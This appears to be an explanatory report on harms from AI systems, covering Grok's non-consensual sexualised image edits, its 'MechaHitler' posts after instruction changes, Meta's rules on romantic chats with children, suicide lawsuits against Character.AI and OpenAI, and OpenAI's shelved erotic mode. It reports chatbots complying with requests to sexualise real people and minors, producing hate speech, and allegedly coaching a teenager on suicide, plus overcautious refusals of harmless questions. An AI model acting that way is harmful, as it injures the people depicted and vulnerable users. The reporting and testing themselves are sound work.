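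xAI took about two weeks to block the main route. On 3 January, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" and an urgent fix. A chatbot can generate an apology that nobody at the company wrote, so the post is weak evidence that a fix was on its way. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Grok was still altering women's photographs on request.

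On 9 January (8 January in some American reports), X limited image requests to paying users. Futurism noted that those users could still undress people in images, and that Grok's website still did so for free. On 14 January, X said it would stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that Grok's separate app still undressed people after that.

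### How one reply became the whole process

Because Grok is built into X, users didn't have to find a separate tool or somewhere to post the result. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that this also merged making a picture, publishing it and directing it at someone into a single public act. People using older tools made the picture in private and could still decide not to share it, but a picture requested from Grok in a public reply is published as soon as it is made.

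X users were already in the habit of calling Grok into other people's conversations, for example to check facts, and the editing feature fitted that habit. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January for AI Forensics, a European research group. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling Grok had not written the original post. Many of the posts were harmless, but at least a quarter of all mentions asked for an image.

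Bouchaud describes one pattern in which teenagers, mostly girls, posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of them as a ballerina. Men then replied with requests to sexualise or humiliate the same girl. Grok complied in every example in the report.

Researchers had expected this kind of abuse to stay in encrypted chats and obscure forums, according to Lawfare. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest such forums, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted 43,000 images of all kinds on X about every two hours, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because a faked video takes more work than an edited photograph.

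### Counts from the peak

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. Researchers checked by hand the images the AI had selected as showing children, and counted only those of people who were clearly under 18. They confirmed 101 images, or 0.5% of the sample, which scales up to about 23,000.

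Sampling error has little effect on the first estimate, because another random sample of the same size would usually change it by no more than 30,000. It has more effect on the second, which has a reasonable range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for images that the AI tool or the reviewers misclassified. The Center also took care not to view anything that might be child sexual abuse material, so its count may omit the worst images.

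The bigger difficulty is the Center's definition of "sexualised", which included any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. A picture like Musk's of himself in a bikini would count. The researchers saw neither the requests nor the original photographs, so the 3 million images include an unknown number that show invented people, people who asked for the picture themselves, or people whose original photograph was just as revealing.

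The Center said plainly that it had not assessed consent, but later accounts soon omitted this caveat. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) begins with news reports of "millions of sexually explicit deepfakes of real and identifiable individuals". Neither the Center nor The New York Times had established that number. Nobody measured the number of non-consensual images, though it may well have been over a million.

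Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified images of women, another classified them as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

Much of the gap between 65% and 41% comes from leaving out men. Bouchaud found that 53% of a separate collection of 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. If women made up the same share in the Center's sample, excluding men would account for about 12 of the 24 percentage points. The rest probably reflects the newspaper's more cautious test of what counted as sexual.

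About 2% of the images in Bouchaud's collection showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of those images weren't sexual. A manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, which is 0.15% of the collection and less than a third of the Center's rate. Most of the period Bouchaud studied came before the surge, and age is hard to judge from a picture.

Other published rates vary even more. TechSpot (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. According to Indicator, the AI-detection company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. The Center's figure, which covers sexualised images in general, was 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and based it only on the images it had observed.

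### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, came closer to counting abuse directly. X refused their request for data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so they set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and recorded the latest conversations on each visit. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

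The accounts collected just over 2 million conversations. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the pictures were still available in 50,041. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, read each of these conversations and compared the pictures before and after editing. It flagged 2,643 in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied.

The model flagged too many conversations, so a reviewer checked each one. The team used only one reviewer to limit how many people had to look at disturbing images. The reviewer confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Without those cases, the share is 2.94%.

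The true rate could be somewhat higher. If the model was wrong about one in a hundred of the conversations it did not flag, it missed about 470 cases and the rate would be 4%. Pictures had disappeared from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X had removed them, and some of these conversations may also have been abusive. Even if all of them were, the rate would rise only from 3.05% to 5.8%.

The abuse continued throughout the five weeks, ranging from a few per cent of image conversations to just over 6% on the worst day. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of them. By then X had limited image requests to subscribers. If that limit worked, X had payment details for the people responsible and could easily have identified the worst offenders.

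About 86% of the conversations targeted one person, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Content creators made up 25.1% of targets, celebrities 23.9% and private individuals 22.7%. Those shares are rough, because the model that categorised the targets chose the right role in only 52% of the cases that people checked. The human reviewers also often disagreed over whether someone was a private individual or a content creator. The share of private individuals may be too low, since some people in the other categories could also be private individuals.

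### Why 65% and 3% can't be compared

It is tempting to read the two best-known percentages as a fall from 65% in January to 3% in March. They measure different things.

| Count | Period | What was counted | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Images | A person in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Images | A photorealistic person in revealing clothes or a sexual situation | 65% |
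| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Images | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations with an image | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 3% |

A hypothetical example shows how much the definition and the unit matter. Suppose Grok makes 1,000 images, and 650 show people in revealing clothes. Of those, 400 show invented people, people who requested the image themselves or people who were already wearing swimwear. The other 250 are edits that strangers requested, and they come from only 100 conversations because the users kept asking for further changes. The remaining 750 images come from 700 conversations. The Center's method would give 65% (650 of 1,000 images), and the Delft method would give 12.5% (100 of 800 conversations).

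The studies also cover different periods. The Center's figures come from the height of a craze, when anyone could use the feature for free. The Delft team began five weeks after X's second set of limits and had no comparable figures from before the limits, so Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the abuse had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

### What it did to the people in the pictures

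Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, was among the first well-known people to complain. Futurism reported that users had Grok alter pictures of her, including one taken when she was 14. She sued xAI in January. Other targets were not public figures. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied "I didn't give you my permission" to a sexualised picture of herself on 5 January. Indicator reported that users also had Grok sexualise pictures of a Holocaust survivor and of the body of Renée Good, whom a US immigration agent had killed on 7 January.

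The best evidence on lasting effects comes from research on image-based sexual abuse in general. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Clare McGlynn and others, based on interviews with 75 participants. Beyond immediate distress, people described isolation, a sense of threat to their whole existence and what the researchers called social rupture, a break with the life and relationships they had before. The interviews took place before modern image generators existed, so they show what kind of harm such images can cause, but not how often Grok's images caused it.

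A fake image can be used to intimidate someone even if it fools no one. In Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, Martone, an advocate who had campaigned for a law on deepfakes, said attackers used nudify apps to make fake pornographic images, posted them, and sent them to the organisation where Martone worked "in an attempt to get me fired".

Martone said that ordinary people who report such images to X rarely get a response. A 2024 audit, also cited by Fontana and colleagues, supports this. Researchers reported test images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported for copyright infringement. The audit came before Grok's editing feature, but it suggests that people who complained in January 2026 were relying on a system that had already failed to act on reports of non-consensual nudity.

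The evidence about children comes mostly from lawsuits, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the claims. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a suit by three teenagers in Tennessee, which alleges that abusers used one girl's high school yearbook and homecoming photographs to make illegal sexual images that then spread online. A survivor of child sexual abuse has also alleged that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). Musk denied knowing that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images".

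xAI reports AI-made child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes tips to the police in the United States. But the organisation has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, according to Harrison Dupré, and that this makes more than 90% of its reports useless.

### How far the fixes worked

The January limits reduced the number of sexualised images posted publicly. Conger and colleagues found that putting the feature behind a paywall cut the number of images significantly. After 14 January, Grok's X account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in somewhat less revealing clothes.

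Much less had changed in private. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, it produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the image to degrade the person.

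Reuters tested Grok again on 27 and 28 January, and it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). That is down from 82% in the earlier test, but with so few requests the fall could be chance. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused identical or nearly identical requests, so xAI's rivals already had safeguards that could block them.

Some of xAI's changes may have protected women better than men. A reporter from The Verge found that Grok would remove the clothes from photographs of him, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. It did this for free in the app, on the website and in X's chatbot window, and he didn't need an account to use the website.

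Public images also continued to appear, though apparently in smaller numbers. NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, quotes an April NBC News report that found dozens of sexual AI images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. In June, WIRED examined hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the material disappeared soon after WIRED asked xAI and X about it. One video on X showed St. Clair dancing in a bikini, five months after she sued.

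The same review reported that users of deepfake forums had complained that Grok had become stricter, and researchers told WIRED that the new filters appeared to have reduced undressing of real people. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI blocked WIRED's test requests, but Gemini also had gaps, blocking one request and fulfilling another.

Many abusive edits look minor on their own. Fontana and colleagues found that three-quarters of their confirmed cases combined two or more kinds of change, such as changes to clothing and pose. A filter that checks each request for forbidden words will miss many of these edits, because the harm depends on the original photograph and the user's earlier requests.

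In November 2026, X said it had designed Grok's safeguards to refuse every request for explicit pictures of children or real people, Harrison Dupré reported. The company blamed users who had deliberately bypassed the safeguards. Canada's privacy commissioner had concluded in June that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked, a finding the companies disputed, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

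Outsiders can check very little of this. Grok posted 4.4 million images on X in the worst nine days. At their early 2026 rate of 10 billion images a month, xAI's models would make about 700 times as many in that time. Multiplying the Delft study's 3% by 10 billion would not give a meaningful estimate, because people may ask for very different things in private. Grok's website keeps images private by default, so xAI would have to search its records to find out how many of them undress real people.

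## Harm from text: hateful output, sexual chats with minors and self-harm

Text mostly does harm through what a reader believes or does afterwards, whereas a faked nude harms the woman in it as soon as someone else sees it. This makes it harder to show that a particular reply from a model hurt someone, and harder still to show that a stricter rule would have prevented the harm. Much of the evidence also comes from lawsuits, which begin with one side's allegations.

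### Hateful output from Tay to Grok

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned partly from the people who talked to it and would repeat phrases on request. Users fed it racist and pro-Nazi remarks, and within a day it was posting similar ones unprompted. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one.

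Microsoft released Tay without the limit the chatbot needed, rather than loosening an existing one. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion so strictly that a harmless mention of Islam could end a conversation.

Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's instructions over a weekend in early July 2025, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Users also got it to describe breaking into a Minnesota man's home and raping him. xAI deleted the instruction the same day and paused Grok's replies that evening.

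xAI's own explanation blames different instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. After experimenting with the wording, xAI singled out three of them:

- Speak bluntly, even if politically correct people take offence.
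- Match the tone and language of whatever post is being answered.
- Sound human and engaging, and don't repeat what the original post already said.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Their effect depended on the posts already in the thread, which Grok draws on when it replies on X. In a thread full of antisemitic jokes, matching the tone meant adding another one, and the instruction to be engaging discouraged refusals. xAI said the lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to engage the user, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

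The Grok incident is unusually good evidence that changed instructions caused harmful output. The worst posts came within a day of the update, and xAI blamed its own wording after testing it, though it gave only a summary of its tests. Its phrase "deprecated code" also makes it sound as if nobody chose the instructions, although someone at xAI must have written them. Musk partly blamed users, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting.

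Some governments reacted quickly. Maginative reported that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan, and that its remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission.

Less than a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration, which buys software for federal agencies, had dropped Grok from a planned offer after the posts. In September, however, it offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents per agency.

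Few agencies seem to have used Grok. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* cites a Reuters review of 2025 government records, which list more than 400 uses of AI from a named vendor. Only three involved Grok or xAI, compared with 234 for OpenAI, 33 for Google and 26 for Anthropic. The posts may have put some agencies off, but xAI also started selling to the government later than OpenAI did, so we can't tell from these numbers how much business it lost because of the posts.

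### Meta's rules on romantic chats with children

xAI called its instructions a mistake, but Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved that company's rules on chatting with children. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of the rules, an internal document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they trained its chatbots. A chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

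Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and 11 other companies. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) says that Meta had authorised its assistants to flirt and role-play romantically with children as young as eight.

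Meta's reasons for its chatbot rules are less certain than the rules themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta had loosened its chatbots' limits to make them more engaging, under pressure from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Using test accounts, including some registered to minors, the newspaper got the chatbots to engage in sexual role-play. Meta called the testing manipulative and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

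That is one response in 5,000. A teenager who received 50 responses a day would see one such response about every 100 days on average, although a few teenagers who sought out such chats probably received most of these responses. The figure depends on what Meta counted as sexual, and its standards had treated "sensual" talk with a child as acceptable.

Meta has since tightened its rules. In late August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance. It announced parental controls in October, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

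### Character.AI gives up its teenage users

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, an app for role-play with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue and made no finding about what caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

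In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end it for them by 25 November. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said minors made up less than 10% of its users. He told TechCrunch that the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier safety changes, and that he expected more to leave.

The company gave no estimate of the revenue it would lose, but Anand expected it to end 2025 with sales running at about $50 million a year. If minors paid as much as adults on average, losing all of them would cost less than $5 million a year. The real loss could be smaller, since fewer teenagers have credit cards, or larger, if age checks annoyed adults. This estimate also excludes what Character.AI would have earned from those teenagers as adults.

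Character.AI's experience supports the claim that companies lose users when they restrict their models, though the company banned a whole kind of use rather than refusing occasional requests. It had built its business on open-ended role-play from the start, so its case doesn't show that loosening a limit caused the harm.

### Grok's companions and teenage test accounts

In *Grok and @grok on X*, Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, assesses a product with looser rules. The group tested Grok's app, website and X account using accounts for ages 13 to 17. The website did not check ages, and the app relied on the age users gave. Anyone who entered an adult's birth date could use the erotic companions, which sent notifications inviting users to resume sexual scenarios and rewarded regular use with new clothing.

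Accounts that gave a teenager's age still received sexual content. After long conversations, Good Rudi, a red panda companion for teenagers, began using adult companions' voices and producing explicit content. Grok also talked with teenage accounts about sexual fetishes and how to make adult content. When a tester discussed pedophilia, Grok replied, "Don't be ashamed; I'm right there with you."

These are test results rather than allegations in a lawsuit, but Common Sense Media doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and its testers were looking for failures. It has also worked with OpenAI, one of xAI's rivals, since 2024. The tests still show how children can get access to material intended for adults. xAI released its erotic companions without a reliable way to tell whether users were adults. A developer with working age checks could allow adults the same material and cause much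 less harm to minors.

### The rule change in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI loosened a content rule for commercial reasons. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, OpenAI came to see refusals as a disruption that weakened users' attachment to ChatGPT and shortened the time they spent on it.

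| Date | OpenAI's written rule | Adam's use, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse to discuss self-harm | None yet |
| May 2024 | Stay in the conversation, but don't encourage or enable self-harm | Regular use began in September, mostly for homework |
| January 2025 | No change | A few dozen chats a day; ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm no longer listed as "disallowed content"; take extra care in risky situations | More than 300 chats a day by April, and ten times as many messages with self-harm language |

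TIME quotes OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, which suggested a reply such as "I can't answer that", and the 2024 rule that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI's reason for the change is disputed. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that it was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". But many people who work with suicidal patients would also advise against ending such a conversation, so the new wording alone doesn't show a commercial motive.

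It is hard to blame the February 2025 change alone, because ChatGPT had begun discussing methods in January, according to the complaint. Adam's messages could have multiplied because the rule changed, because he was becoming more ill, or both. Changing the written rules also doesn't immediately change the model, because OpenAI has to train it to follow them.

The May 2024 change is a more plausible cause, because a model that refused all talk of self-harm could not have become his confidant on the subject. But the new rule still prohibited enabling self-harm, and under the published version, the model was supposed to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources. If ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death and urged him to hide it from his family, as the complaint alleges, it broke the looser rule as well.

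The family's original complaint alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing stopped the conversations. If that is true, detection wasn't the main problem either. A classifier protects users only if the developer connects it to an effective response.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint had quoted his chats selectively.

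Both accounts could be accurate, since ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and also given him dangerous advice. Those referrals took place over about seven months, and by the end he was having more than 300 chats a day. The count would be more informative if OpenAI also published the share of his messages about suicide that received a referral.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. This admission supports the family's claim that prolonged use was dangerous, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI relaxed its rules to make people stay longer.

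### What the states allege

Similar cases followed, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that a court combined several of them into a single California proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that on 1 December 2026 families were still fighting over whether OpenAI could be held responsible. One of these families is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

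On 1 June, Florida became the first of several states to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally, calls ChatGPT a public nuisance and cites Adam's death. It also alleges that ChatGPT told a student how to operate a handgun minutes before he killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. It further alleges that some of the dead might still be alive without ChatGPT.

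On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for allegedly promising safety while knowing that its products were harmful. The states also accuse it of using flattery and imitating human emotion to keep people talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

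A developer with strict rules could lose a deception case by exaggerating its safety, while a permissive developer might defeat one by having warned users honestly. A state could therefore win by showing that a developer misled users, without proving that any particular rule change led to a death.

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply to the eight suits that it has built protections for teenagers and that they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is reassuring about most teenagers, but it is weak evidence about the few who use ChatGPT for hours, and the lawsuits are mostly about people like them.

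The states want the courts to make OpenAI change ChatGPT and pay penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Oregon filed its own suit on 17 November, seeking $2.035 billion, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). That is less than three weeks of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but similar awards in many states would be much harder for OpenAI to pay. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over social media and children.

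### What studies of heavy use can show

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't measure how many of these people ChatGPT makes better or worse.

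Altman offered another estimate in a September 2025 interview, based on population figures rather than chat logs. He reasoned that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide and that about a tenth of the world's population talks to ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 of the people who die each week had been talking to it. If he is roughly right, many ChatGPT users would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A growing list of deaths therefore can't show how many it caused, although a transcript can be strong evidence about an individual case.

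*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more.

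Florida's complaint cites this result as evidence of harm, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The experiment can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because every participant had one. It also didn't compare strict content rules with loose ones.

Other studies that Florida cites have different limits:

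- Researchers at Florida Atlantic University surveyed teenagers who use chatbots. About 13% reported exposure to suicidal messages, and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. These are the teenagers' own accounts, and they cover chatbots in general.
- Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) analysed teenagers' Reddit posts about relying too much on AI companions and found all six components that psychologists associate with behavioural addiction. Posts about overuse can show what it is like but not how common it is.
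- Andrew Clark (2025), a psychiatrist at Boston University, posed as troubled teenagers with ten chatbots. Nine of them supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. His study tests the chatbots' replies, and no real teenager acted on them.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT in August 2025, and judged 53% of its 1,200 responses to be harmful. ChatGPT often gave a brief warning before providing a detailed plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. This is good evidence that ChatGPT complies with harmful requests, but the researchers deliberately chose prompts about dangerous subjects, so ordinary teenagers would see such answers far less often.

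Together these studies make harm plausible, especially for heavy users and people who are already unwell, but they do not estimate how many people looser restrictions have harmed.

### When refusing also hurts

A refusal can also harm someone in distress. A person who confides in a chatbot may have nobody else to talk to, and a scripted refusal could feel like another rejection. Ateev Mehrotra, who co-wrote a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that they mostly "put it right back on the person" by only recommending a hotline.

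McBain, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the questions clinicians had rated high-risk, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini was also the least likely to answer harmless questions, including requests for basic statistics. Its caution probably kept some dangerous information from users, but it also kept harmless information from students and worried parents. The researchers asked each question on its own, so they didn't test long conversations, where OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken.

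There is some evidence that talking to a chatbot can help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot, or join a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, more than in the waiting-list group. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, whereas no clinician watches ChatGPT's chats. The trial therefore supports careful, supervised conversation more than looser limits on a general chatbot.

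The Raine family wants ChatGPT to verify users' ages and to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Ending those conversations would stop the exchanges that the family's complaint describes as most dangerous, while still letting a teenager say that he is miserable. It could also cut him off when he is most at risk, unless the product put him in touch with a person.

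OpenAI has added alerts that can bring in another person without ending the chat. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive safety notifications, and in February 2026 the company said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Both work only if someone has set them up before the crisis, and a teenager who knows that ChatGPT may alert his parents could take the conversation to another chatbot.

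## Why OpenAI planned an erotic mode for ChatGPT and dropped it

In October 2025, while the Raine family's lawsuit was pending, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults. Five months later it put the plan on hold without having released anything. The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times reported on the argument inside the company, which makes this the best-documented case of a developer weighing demand for sexual material against its possible harm. Most of their sources were unnamed, and OpenAI has confirmed only part of what they said.

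### From a December launch to no date

OpenAI had been considering erotica since at least May 2024, when it published rules for its models and said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer it "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the rules, told NPR that the company wanted to give people as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed, but that enabling deepfakes was "out of the question, period" (Michigan Public, 2024).

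Altman's post of 14 October 2025 set a date for launching the erotic mode. According to Futurism, the post surprised many of OpenAI's own staff and executives, and it came only hours after the company had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being. Altman then said that people had focused on erotica much more than he expected, and that it was just one example of giving adults more freedom (Fortune, 2025).

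| Date of statement | Launch date given | Reason OpenAI gave for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | December 2025 | Age checks would be in wider use by then |
| 11 December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Age prediction had to improve first |
| Early March 2026 | None | Other work mattered to more users |
| 26 March 2026 | None, "on hold" | Long-term research had to come first, and core products needed attention |

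Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced the first delay, according to Peters (2025) in The Verge's *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026*. In March, a spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI would focus on "gains in intelligence, personality improvements, personalization" and making ChatGPT more proactive, according to Android Authority (2026). The company still sounded committed to the mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* quotes the spokesperson as saying that OpenAI believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

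OpenAI has not announced a new date since. In September, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. The main change since March has been to add restrictions for minors. On 18 August, OpenAI began moving under-18s to a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, which must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

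### What OpenAI stood to gain

The Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI published no forecast. Two people told the Financial Times that some of the company's investors saw "relatively small upside" in the product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

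An erotic mode could have added little to OpenAI's revenue and still been a large business by most companies' standards. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, OpenAI takes in about $40 billion a year, so a product would have to bring in $400 million to add 1%. At $20 a month, that would require about 1.7 million people to subscribe, or not cancel, because of the erotic mode, which is about one in 600 of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that many would have paid. But $400 million is eight times the annual sales Character.AI expected, which may be why a specialist company would want a business that OpenAI's investors thought was barely worth pursuing.

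### Objections from advisers and staff

The council that OpenAI introduced on the day of Altman's post includes psychologists, a paediatrician and researchers who study how technology affects children. It can advise OpenAI but cannot veto its decisions. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

OpenAI briefed the council on the erotic mode in January 2026, and its members unanimously objected, The Decoder reports. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming deeply attached to ChatGPT, said the result could be a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI had told the council it planned to go ahead anyway.

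The phrase is a prediction about a product the public never used, and the four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI on heavy chatbot use didn't test erotica. The worry was still reasonable, because OpenAI had admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and an erotic companion gives a lonely user a strong reason to have them.

Some employees raised similar concerns, warning of compulsive use, users drifting towards more extreme material, and chats displacing real relationships. According to Business Today (2026), one senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their decision to leave and that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

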